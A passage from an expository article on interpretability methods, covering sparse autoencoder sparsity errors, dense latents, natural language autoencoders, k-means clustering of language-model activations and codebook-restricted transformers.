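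An SAE whose L0 is too low mixes features even when neither always accompanies the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with artificial activations made from 50 known, perpendicular features, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with L0 = 11 learned the true features. With L0 = 5, every latent also contained parts of other features that tended to occur with its own. Latents also contained negative amounts of features that tended not to occur with their own. For example, in a language model, the latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature.

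The mixed latents reconstruct activations better than the true features under the same limit. With five latents allowed, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. They also prove that the true features do not give the lowest error whenever L0 is too low. At L0 = 1, the trained SAE again had a lower error than the true features, and its latents barely resembled them. Training an SAE with one active latent is therefore a poor way to find an activation's dominant feature, because the latents will tend to be blends that represent common combinations of features as well as one direction can.

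Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but at L0 = 18 many latents were still correct. A wrong L0 is harder to detect in a language model, where nobody knows the right value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that in their artificial data, the latents' directions were least similar to one another at the correct L0. In Gemma-2-2B, small sets of latents best predict known properties of the text at the L0 that minimises this similarity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If so, the usual counts of several dozen active features are more likely to be too low than too high. But the evidence from real models is indirect, and the correct number probably varies between tokens.

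### When several latents represent one feature

Other errors inflate the count. Zhang and Wang looked at pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. In 15% of these pairs, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other did too, so counting both may count one feature twice. In another 22%, the two fired at largely separate positions. For example, an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M has two latents with different labels because one fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Adding either latent's direction to the model's activations usually raised the score of the same next token, "aim", by a similar amount.

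Some latents fire on a large fraction of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma Scope. Such latents can make up a good part of the average L0, which is the sum of all the latents' firing rates. For example, a hundred latents that each fire on 20% of tokens add 20 to it. Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent positive and negative values along a single line.

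The evidence suggests that dense latents reflect something in the model rather than an accident of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from activations in layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned hardly any dense latents, whereas removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect. Some dense latents track how far the token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others track parts of speech. Near the output, some raise or lower the scores of words that start with a particular letter. These features carry little information about the subject of the text, so a one-phrase summary would normally omit them, but predicting the next word requires them.

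A few dense latents may have no fixed meaning. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one latent or the other in such pairs, then asked a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For this pair, the answer was "unclear" in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such latents mark whichever topic is currently active. If so, a label based on one text would be wrong for the next, and a label that fitted every text would be too vague to be useful.

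Ordinary latents can have misleading labels too. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines public SAEs for Llama 3.1. A latent labelled "references to coffee" also fires on "coffin" because it responds to the letters "coff". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fires just as readily on photographic exposure.

Zhang and Wang tested whether labels are less reliable for latents that take a large share of activations. They gave a language model a latent's label and three texts that activate the latent weakly, moderately and strongly, and asked it to order the texts by activation strength. Guessing would succeed one time in six. For the quarter of latents with the largest average share, the model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the others. The difference is small, and two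 of the seven types of SAE, including JumpReLU, did not show it. If anything, though, labels are slightly less reliable for the latents that single-feature descriptions would name most often.

### Counting features without an SAE

An L0 of 59 therefore doesn't show that an activation has 59 features, because absorption and mixing can hide features and duplicate latents can cause one to be counted twice. Artificial data with known features allow a more direct test, as with the toy networks.

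In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a small transformer on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. A tree of hidden symbols generates each sentence, with every symbol producing two symbols on the level below. Because all the hidden symbols were known, regression could find the directions that encode them without an SAE. In the fourth of the model's five layers, the activation used to predict the last token encodes one symbol that summarises tokens 29 and 30, another for tokens 25 to 28, and a third for tokens 17 to 24. All three help to predict the last token, so naming only the strongest would omit information the model uses.

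### Whether strong latents affect the output

A latent with a large weight may have little effect on what the model writes. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, using latents that respond to a single word and its variants. It is easy to check what such a latent means and whether deleting it lowers the model's score for that word, as expected. They compared each deletion with deleting a random latent of similar strength from the same SAE.

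Deleting the single-word latents lowered the score significantly more than deleting the comparison latents in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model and SAE. The comparison latents fired about as strongly, so strength alone doesn't explain the difference. Even the weakest quarter of the single-word latents had more effect than random latents of matching strength.

Most of the effects are modest. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, deleting a latent lowered the word's score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. The scores are logarithmic, so the word's odds fall by about 2% and 23%, respectively. Latents for ordinary nouns had a smaller effect than latents for numbers, and only 13% of the noun latents changed the score by more than 0.1.

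The SAE affects whether the deleted information remains available. With the SAEs for Llama and a related model, the word's rank in a readout at the same layer stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of latents, which suggests that other latents carry the same information. With Gemma Scope SAEs for the two Gemma 2 models, this happened for 62–71% of latents. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the strongest latent on a token matters more than the others. But their results show that single-word latents can matter even when weak, so keeping only the strongest latent could change the output.

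Sun and colleagues describe dense latents in a part of the residual stream that accounts for much of an activation's length but has little direct effect on which word comes next. This part can still affect how confident the model is. Before the final step, the model divides the activation by its overall size, so a large component in this part makes all the others smaller and the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one such component, the model became more confident, and the effect was much weaker if they kept the divisor fixed. Such a component could be the largest in the activation without corresponding to anything in the text.

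### Tokens with very long activations

A few tokens in a text, often including the first, can have activations ten to a hundred times longer than the rest. Their length carries little information about the text. A language model reads from left to right, so the activation at the first token depends only on that token, which in many models is the same start marker every time. One explanation for the long activations is that each attention head has to divide a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, and heads with nothing useful to retrieve often put most of it on the first token. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of their dense latents track this signal.

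These tokens can make a poor description look good. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the first activation is 50 times longer than each of the others. Its squared length is 2,500 times that of each other activation, so it accounts for 2,500/3,499, or 71%, of the total squared length. A single direction that reproduces the first activation and misses the other 999 entirely would score 71%. To avoid this, researchers often rescale activations to the same length before they measure errors. Gao and colleagues did so for their SAEs, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does so because lengths vary considerably between positions and models.

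### Descriptions in whole sentences

Natural language autoencoders avoid counting latents by describing an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of it. The second was trained to reproduce the activation from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with SAEs, which learn a dictionary whose entries researchers must label afterwards.

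Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the models on summaries of the text before each activation, after which the models explained 30–40% of the variance. Further training on reconstruction raised this to 60–80%. The descriptions are typically several short paragraphs on different themes.

In one example, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and looked at the activation at the line break that follows. The description of that activation mentioned playful verse, a carrot, the expected structure of a joke and "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. "End of a line of verse" would be an accurate single-feature description, but it would leave out the planned rhyme.

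To check whether the model used this plan, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrot" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. So at least one theme beyond the poem's form affected what the model wrote.

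We can't count features by counting the themes in a description, because descriptions often contain false details, though the general theme is usually right. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that such errors are hard to interpret. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, it is probably wrong about the activation as well as the text, but we can't rule out that the model was representing dogs.

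Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for properties that the model doesn't report when asked. They tried to identify the age group of a blogger, the period of an old book and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. For each text, they generated descriptions of four to eight Qwen3-8B activations at random positions. They then asked Qwen3-8B for the property in 32 ways, giving it either the text or only the descriptions. For almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. The activations therefore contain information about the writer as well as the current word, although combining several descriptions makes it hard to tell how much of this is in any one activation.

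Some features last much longer than others. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over longer and longer stretches of text before describing them. For models trained to keep a word secret, the word appeared in fewer descriptions as the stretches grew, because the signal was concentrated at the start of the model's answer. When Qwen3-8B had invented a fact, the descriptions showed more signs that its activations represented the fact as invented as the stretches grew, until they were longer than the invented passage. An activation inside such a passage can contain this lasting feature along with others that apply only to the current token.

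Better reconstruction does not always produce a more informative description. During the first 100 training steps in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the descriptions got better at identifying a book's period and the technique the model used on a maths problem. They then got worse, even though reconstruction continued to improve. One likely reason is that these properties contribute little to the vector, so training replaced them with details that contribute more. In the extreme case, a description could repeat the original text, which would allow a good reconstruction without identifying any of the features in the activation.

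## Clustering experiments that assign one centre to each activation

Sparse autoencoders usually describe an activation with dozens of latents, while clustering places it in a single group. The best-known clustering algorithm, *k-means*, sorts activations into a chosen number of clusters and represents each by its *centroid*, or centre, the mean of its members. Here, an activation's dominant feature is whatever its nearest centre represents. In small language models, replacing each activation with its nearest centre reproduces a surprisingly large share of the variance, but this is weak evidence that each activation contains only one feature.

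### K-means as a dictionary with L0 = 1

K-means starts with $k$ centres, often $k$ activations picked at random. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each step lowers the total squared distance between activations and their centres, or leaves it unchanged:

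$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{a \in R_j} \|a - c_j\|^2$$

Here $R_j$ is the region of activation space closer to centre $c_j$ than to any other centre. The algorithm can stop at an arrangement that isn't the best one, so researchers often run it several times.

Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show that k-means is also a simple kind of autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation into a list $z$ of $k$ numbers, with a 1 for the nearest centre and 0 for all the others. Its decoder multiplies this list by a matrix $C$ whose columns are the centres, which gives back the nearest centre:

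$$\hat a = Cz = c_j$$

K-means minimises the total squared reconstruction error of this autoencoder. It therefore learns a dictionary of $k$ elements and describes each activation with one of them, so L0 = 1. An SAE is more flexible because it can combine several elements and give each one a different weight. With 4,096 centres, k-means can produce only 4,096 reconstructions, whereas a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents and two active at a time can choose among about 8.4 million pairs and also vary the two weights.

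The encoders are more alike than they look. The squared distance from an activation to a centre is

$$\|a - c_j\|^2 = \|a\|^2 - 2\,c_j \cdot a + \|c_j\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest value of $c_j \cdot a - \tfrac{1}{2}\|c_j\|^2$. This is a dot product plus a constant, which an SAE's encoder also computes for each latent. A TopK SAE with one active latent can therefore divide activation space exactly as k-means does. It can also vary the weight, so it should reconstruct activations at least as well if training finds a good solution.

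K-means learns a dictionary with L0 = 1, which means it represents each activation with one centre, and that centre has to account for everything in the activation. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes a visualisation that instead decomposes each activation into several features and colours each token by the feature with the largest weight, such as "pronouns" or "auxiliary verbs". The weights of the other features are still available.

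### Rays, planes and combinations

If the features are directions, the number active at once determines the shape that the activations form. If the offset $b$ is zero and a single feature is active, the activation is $w_i d_i$, which lies on a ray from the origin along $d_i$. Eight features in three-dimensional space give eight such rays, with no activations between them. When two features are active, the activation $w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2$ can lie anywhere in the flat wedge between their rays, and eight features give 28 such wedges. If about 100 features are active in a space of several thousand dimensions, the activations fill roughly 100-dimensional slices, and most of the space is still empty.

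If activations lie on separate rays, a probe along one feature's direction should read close to zero on most tokens, apart from some interference, and give a large value only when the feature is present. Probes typically give scores well away from zero on most tokens, which doesn't match this prediction. This could be because a probe picks up several features at once, or because the feature it is meant to detect is nearly always active in the texts tested.

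K-means covers the activations with points rather than rays, so its score can be misleading in both directions. Suppose there are 100 equally common features with perpendicular directions, and exactly one is active on each input, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. A dictionary with one active element and an adjustable weight would explain all the variance. K-means with a centre halfway along each feature's ray explains only 75%, because a single point can't represent different strengths of the same feature.

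Adding one more centre at the origin and moving the others to points two thirds of the way along their rays raises the variance explained to 89%. The new centre is the nearest one for the weakest third of every feature's activations, so its cluster contains activations from all 100 features, and no single feature's label would describe it.

The score can also be perfect when every activation contains several features. Suppose each activation contains one of the four colours and one of the four shapes from the first section, and these eight features have perpendicular directions and a weight of 1 when present. Four centres, one for each colour, explain 50% of the variance. Sixteen centres, one for each coloured shape, explain 100%. The activations are the same in both cases, and the score doubles only because each combination has its own centre.

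With 4,096 centres, k-means could have a centre for every combination of six properties that have four possible values each, and with 16,384 it could do the same for seven. An SAE could describe the seven-property activations with 28 latents, seven of them active at a time. Both methods would explain all the variance, but only the SAE would show that a red circle and a red square share a property. If the strengths of the features also vary, k-means needs many more centres.

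### One centre per activation in Pythia-70M and GPT-2

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, ran k-means on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. SAEs can compress these activations into about 100 active latents and still explain most of the variance. Heimersheim had considered this fairly strong evidence that activations are made of sparse features. But if activations form clusters instead, an SAE could explain most of the variance by learning the clusters, and an ordinary clustering method should do about as well.

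The experiment used activations from layers 3 and 4, computed on web texts of 128 tokens. Heimersheim placed about 4,000 or 16,000 centres, to match the number of latents in a public set of SAEs for the same layers. Some runs used 100,000 activations to place the centres and others used a million. With 100,000 activations and 16,000 centres, each centre had only about six activations on average.

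Representing each activation by one centre explained 72–87% of the variance. This is comparable to the simplest sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but better SAEs often explain over 90%. Using the centres as the directions of an SAE with one active latent, so that the weight on each centre could vary, did slightly better than plain k-means. Heimersheim also tried clustering after principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. This combination did roughly as well as the simplest SAEs.

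Before correcting these figures, Heimersheim reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched it. That comparison used different definitions of variance explained for the clusters and the SAEs, which made a large difference. Heimersheim had also forgotten to subtract the mean when computing the variance, but fixing this changed little. After the corrections, the scores for clustering and SAEs fell roughly along one line on a logarithmic plot, and Heimersheim no longer considered the result evidence for or against SAEs.

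Another researcher first checked the original result on GPT-2, using 3,072 centres, four times the number of dimensions. One centre per activation explained about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents, but the researcher advised treating this quick check with caution. When the researcher tried to reproduce the result on Pythia, one centre per activation explained only 60%. Using Heimersheim's first formula raised this to 72%, still below the figures Heimersheim had reported at the time. The two researchers did not settle what caused the rest of the gap.

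On GPT-2, k-means did about as well as a TopK SAE with four active latents. This is odd because an SAE with four active latents can do everything that one with a single active latent can, so in principle it should have scored higher. SAE training may not have found the best solution. One participant in the discussion asked whether k-means had an advantage because it goes through the data many times, while SAEs are often trained on each activation only once.

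### What a score of 87% can come from

Some of the variance may be easy to explain. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 82% of the variance in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, one of the two layers that Heimersheim clustered, lies along a single direction. This is because a small number of tokens have very long activations, as described in the previous section. A handful of centres spaced along this direction could separate the long activations from the ordinary ones and explain most of the 82%, even if they held no information about the text's meaning.

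We can estimate how much a centre explains beyond this. If the clusters reproduce the main direction exactly and explain 87% of the total variance, their share of the remaining variance is

$$\frac{87 - 82}{100 - 82} \approx 28\%$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the same layer, with 64 active latents, explain 98% of the total variance and 89% of the variance outside the main direction. One centre explains only 11 percentage points less of the total variance than 64 latents do, but it would explain about 60 points less of the variance outside the main direction. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different texts. If the clustering score were lower, one centre would explain even less of the variance outside the main direction.

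In Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model, SAEs trained by Delisle and Tan explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the main direction. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the main direction accounts for 97% of the variance with the texts' first tokens included and about 4% without them. The 87% from the GPT-2 clustering check is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the variance came from first tokens.

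Heimersheim also tried clustering random data, which by construction has no features to find, and got a similar score of 70–85%. Heimersheim had not checked the code for this run and warned others not to trust it. The result also depends on what kind of random data it was. Choosing one of 16,384 centres conveys 14 bits of information. If the data are normally distributed and vary equally in all 512 dimensions, information theory limits the variance that this choice can explain on new data to

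$$1 - 2^{-2 \times 14/512} \approx 4\%$$

A score of 70–85% therefore suggests either a mistake or random data that vary mostly along a few directions, as the real activations do. The second possibility would be a strong reason not to treat the Pythia result as evidence of clusters. If 82% of the variance lies along one line and the data are normally distributed along it, sixteen well-placed centres explain about 81% of the total variance, even though the data have no clusters or features.

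Reconstruction can improve without the method finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, about as much as the lower end of Heimersheim's range. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. These SAEs were allowed the correct number of active latents. A centre has to represent about 20 features with one vector, so there is even less reason to expect centres to match features.

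Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for SAEs that could learn their directions freely. A large dictionary can apparently reconstruct activations fairly well even when its directions are mostly arbitrary.

None of these scores measures how a centre affects the model's output. Heimersheim considered this effect a more important test than reconstruction, and thought SAEs might do much better on it.

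### Small models and larger ones

Another objection to the Pythia experiment is that small models may be unusually easy to cluster. A participant in the discussion suggested that their features are mostly about individual tokens. If the activation at "the" depends mainly on the word itself, one centre can represent it well, and a few thousand common tokens make up most of ordinary English text. In a larger model, the activation at "the" may also carry information about the topic, the sentence structure and what is likely to come next. It would then belong to several clusters, but k-means would assign it to only one.

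This fits the estimate for GPT-4 in the previous section, where one latent from a dictionary of 16 million explains about 28% of the variance, far less than one of 16,000 centres explains in Pythia-70M. But Gao and colleagues also rescaled the activations to the same length and trained SAEs instead of using k-means, so model size isn't the only difference. A proper test of the objection would cluster small and large models in the same way.

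Even in a small model, a cluster for one token may contain several features. Heimersheim looked briefly at the texts nearest to some of the centres and found that they shared related words or contexts, much like the texts that activate an SAE latent. The texts in a cluster of activations at "the" would also share a word, but the cluster's centre could still contain separate features for articles, for words that begin with T and for an upcoming noun, because these nearly always occur together at that word.

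Another response was that an activation's meaning might depend on the region of space it lies in rather than the directions that make it up. K-means would then be as natural a tool as an SAE, and a good clustering score would not be surprising. Heimersheim replied that this would be a major departure from how most interpretability researchers think about activations.

### Clusters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

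In 2026, a researcher clustered nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model about a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M. The activations came from 50,000 documents, each cut off after 512 tokens, and included every token except the first in each document. The researcher subtracted the mean from each activation and rescaled it to length 1, so very long activations could not dominate the result.

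K-means first divided a sample of one million activations into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. The first 64 included clusters for adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names and biomedical terms. Two rounds of splitting divided the nouns into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits were less meaningful. For example, after the verb cluster was split, "is", "was", "are" and "be" each appeared in both halves.

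Several clusters contained the word "in". One held it after a verb, another in medical texts, and a third at the start of a sentence. Each is easy to describe, but the description has to mention both the word and its context. They look like centres for recurring combinations, as with the coloured shapes. The single-feature description "the word *in*" would be accurate for all three but would not distinguish them.

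To test whether the clusters were coherent, the researcher collected the 20 examples closest to each centre, with the relevant token marked in each. The researcher then gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 examples, one from a single cluster and a decoy with one example from each of 20 different clusters. The model picked the real cluster about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did nearly as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048. When the researcher repeated the test with an SAE that had 65,536 latents, the language model picked the real latent only about 79% of the time.

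Clustering scored higher, but the two sets of examples are not comparable. With 64 clusters, there were about 161,000 candidates per cluster, so the 20 examples were the closest 0.01%. The researcher estimated that each SAE latent had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 examples were about half of them and included many weak activations. Weak activations are often harder to interpret, as earlier sections described for neurons, and this alone might explain the SAE's lower score.

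The estimate of 39 comes from dividing 2.55 million activations by the number of latents, which assumes that each activation counts for only one latent. If the 2.55 million are tokens and about 50 latents fire on each, the average latent would have nearly 2,000 candidates, and the top 20 would be the strongest 1%. The clusters would still have an advantage, but a smaller one. A fairer comparison would draw examples from the same part of each range, such as the top 1%, and also test examples chosen at random from the whole cluster.

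The test is also limited as evidence for single-feature descriptions, because the judge can succeed by noticing one thing that the 20 real examples share, such as the same marked word. It doesn't have to find everything they share, or anything that distinguishes one member of the cluster from another. A score of 97% therefore shows that the examples nearest a centre have a common property, but not how many other features their activations contain.

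The researcher also tested whether the centres affect what the model writes. In one example, the prompt ended in "import java", and the model normally continued with names from Java's standard library. The researcher replaced the last token's activation with a vector pointing towards the centre of a cluster for "org", a word that begins many other Java package names. The model then continued with names from an "org" package. In the other example, the prompt broke off mid-sentence after "was". When the researcher replaced the activation with the centre of a full-stop cluster, the model started a new sentence with a capital letter.

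Both results suggest that a centre contains enough information to act as a typical token of its kind, but two examples are too few to establish how often this works. The substitution also used the centre of a different cluster, so it tested whether centres can change the output. Testing whether one centre adequately describes an activation would require replacing many activations with the centres of their own clusters and measuring how much the model's predictions change. Even if the predictions stayed the same, several features could be responsible, because a centre is an average of whole activations and keeps whatever they have in common.

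## Networks restricted to one code per component

Researchers can test whether one vector from a fixed list can stand in for an activation by making the substitution throughout a network and checking whether the network still works. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) gave each transformer component, meaning an attention head or an MLP layer, its own list of vectors, called a *codebook*. The component could output only the sum of $k$ vectors, or *codes*, from its codebook. Here, the dominant feature of a component's output is whatever the code most similar to that output represents. On an artificial task, a small transformer worked almost normally with one code per attention head, but made many more errors when its MLP layers also had to use one code each.

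### Choosing and training the codes

For an output $a$, the method computes its cosine similarity with every code $c_i$:

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\|a\|\,\|c_i\|}$$

The method compares a component's activation vector $a$ with each code by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions agree, regardless of length. It then replaces $a$ with the sum of the $k$ most similar codes. Each chosen code is added in full, however closely it matches $a$. With $k = 1$ and 10,000 codes, a component can produce only 10,000 different outputs, so its output conveys about 13 bits. A vector of 1,024 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 16,384 bits.

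This rule allows a code to combine several features. In the example with weights 6, 3 and 2, a code along the dominant direction has a similarity of 6/7, or about 0.86, to the activation. A code along the whole activation has a similarity of 1, so it would be chosen instead.

Tamkin and colleagues started from trained models and then fine-tuned the model and the codebooks together, using two losses:

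$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda L_{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

Training uses two losses. The first is the usual language-model loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The second is the squared distance between a component's original output and the codes that replace it. The second loss adjusts only the codes and keeps their lengths under control, since cosine similarity ignores length.

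Choosing a code complicates training, which uses gradients to measure how tiny changes affect the loss. A tiny change in $a$ usually leaves the choice of code unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The *straight-through estimator* avoids this by computing gradients as if $a$ had passed through the codebook unaltered. Only the chosen codes receive updates.

### A state machine with 100 states

The artificial task uses a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state can lead to ten others, which were chosen at random when the machine was built and are equally likely to come next. The model sees the sequence one digit at a time, so it has to combine two digits to identify the current state and then predict the digits of a permitted next state. The model is a transformer with four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP that Tamkin and colleagues count as having 128 neurons.

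They had each model generate sequences and measured how many of its transitions were valid. Guessing states at random would give 10%.

| Components with codebooks | Codes used at once ($k$) | Codebook size | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.8% |
| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 91.5% |
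| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 95.8% |

Restricting each attention head to one code barely hurt performance. When each MLP layer was also restricted to one code, more than a third of the transitions were invalid, although next-token accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 45.3%. The models also differ in codebook size, which complicates the comparison. Codebook size can't explain the improvement from one code to four, because the model with four codes had smaller codebooks. But the codebooks in the model with 16 codes were ten times as large as those in the model with four, so the extra codes and the larger codebooks may both have helped.

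A shortage of codes doesn't explain the errors at $k = 1$. Identifying one of 100 states takes less than 7 bits, about half of what a single code out of 10,000 can convey. The errors may be partly due to the model leaving most of its codes unused. In the last MLP layer, only 247 were ever active.

### What a single code represented

Tamkin and colleagues studied the model with one code per component in detail, despite its errors. In the last three MLP layers, they found codes for particular states, such as one that is active on the 0 of state 40. Other codes are active on a particular digit after a particular state, and the machine allows 686 such combinations. The 128 neurons are enough to give each of the 100 states its own neuron, but too few to do the same for the combinations.

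Each state code was tested as a detector for its state and compared with the best single neuron. On average, 97.1% of the tokens on which a code was active belonged to the right state. The best neuron for each code, with its threshold set to catch the same share of the state's occurrences, averaged 70.5%.

The codes also affect the model's predictions. Replacing the active MLP codes with codes for a different state shifted the predicted next digits most of the way to those appropriate for the new state. With the state-plus-digit codes, the match was almost exact. Changing a single MLP layer, or all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect, so several MLP layers seem to carry the same information.

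In later layers, more of the codes covered several states. States that shared a code tended to have similar next-digit probabilities, so these codes may represent the model's upcoming prediction rather than its past input. Merging similar states could also cause some of the invalid transitions if the model then treats their permitted next states as interchangeable.

A code that represents both a state and a digit is one code but arguably two features, like the neuron for a red circle in the first section. A code can also leave out distinctions. In *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026), a model has 30 codes for arithmetic, and one of them is active on the tens digit in both addition and subtraction, with or without carrying. "Tens digit" describes that code well but doesn't identify the calculation the model is working on.

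### Twenty codes at one token

A network restricted to one code per component still has many codes per token, because each component adds its output to the residual stream. The state-machine model has sixteen attention heads and four MLP layers, so the stream at each token ends up with twenty codes plus the token's embedding. One label could describe each component's output perfectly while the stream contained several features, as with the separate colour and shape neurons in the first section.

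In the state-machine model, codes in the first MLP layer represent the current digit, and codes in later MLP layers represent the state. Some attention heads have a single code for all the states that begin with a certain digit. Tamkin and colleagues placed the codebooks before the components' outputs join the residual stream because leaving the stream intact makes deep networks easier to train. A test of one code per token position would have to restrict the stream itself.

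### How many codes language models needed

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They put codebooks on either the attention heads or the MLP layers and left the other components unrestricted. The model has 24 layers, with 16 attention heads in each.

| Model | Codes per component | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
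| 410M, no codebooks | – | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | – | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, attention | 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, attention | 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, MLP | 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, MLP in 16 parts | 64 per part | 2.57 | 48.5% |

None of these models uses a single code. With eight codes per attention head, the model performed about as well as an unrestricted one less than half its size. Its 24 layers have 16 heads each, so the heads add 3,072 codes to the residual stream at each token. MLP layers were again harder to restrict, and 100 codes were not enough to match the smaller model. The best MLP result came from splitting each output into 16 parts, each with its own codebook. This uses 1,024 codes to describe a vector of 1,024 numbers, so the description is not short.

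Some codes have clear meanings, such as months or names that start with B, but many in this larger model do not. For codes that looked interpretable, the researchers wrote simple text-matching rules and found that the codes matched these rules much more precisely than the best neurons did. This comparison probably favoured the codes, because the researchers had chosen them for their clear meanings.

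A topic-steering experiment gives some evidence on whether the other codes matter. In heads that had a code for a topic such as football, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight active codes with the topic code. Averaged over four topics, the share of generated texts that mentioned the topic rose from 14% to 44%. Replacing all eight with copies of the topic code raised it to 86%. The seven codes left in place in the first test may have kept the model on its original subject, but the difference could also arise because eight copies add up to a much longer vector than one.

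### What fine-tuning contributes

These results come from networks that could adapt to their codebooks. A network might learn to send its information through single codes even if it previously combined many features in each output. *Transformer-FSQ*, a method for compressing what a model stores about earlier tokens, trains all its restricted layers together so that later layers can adjust to errors from earlier ones (*Transformer-FSQ*, 2026).

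Tamkin and colleagues also trained codebooks for attention heads while keeping the rest of the network fixed, which is closer to a test of the original network. The state-machine row shows valid transitions, and the other rows show next-token accuracy.

| Model | Network fine-tuned | Network fixed, codes trained on prediction | Network fixed, codes trained on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 96.4% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
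| One-layer model, children's stories | 57.9% | 47.1% | 51.7% |
| 24-layer model, WikiText-103 | 46.2% | 31.2% | 28.4% |

In the state-machine model, restricting each head to one code caused many errors in the original network but almost no harm after fine-tuning. This is evidence that the original heads conveyed information that a single code lost. The researchers did not tune these comparison runs thoroughly, so better codes might narrow the gap. Even so, success after fine-tuning shows only that a network can work with one code per head, not that the original network already did.

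The codebooks also cut the 410M model's speed by about half, even with a fast search method. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) lists slower inference and mostly qualitative evidence of interpretability as drawbacks of the approach.

### Later discrete and sparse bottlenecks

Several later studies put codes or sparse features inside a model, or between its layers. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a second network to predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, with one code per token in between. The codes reflect context as well as the word. For example, "entertainment" got one code in a negative movie review and a different one in a positive review. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) learns codes for a single layer, much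 as k-means does.

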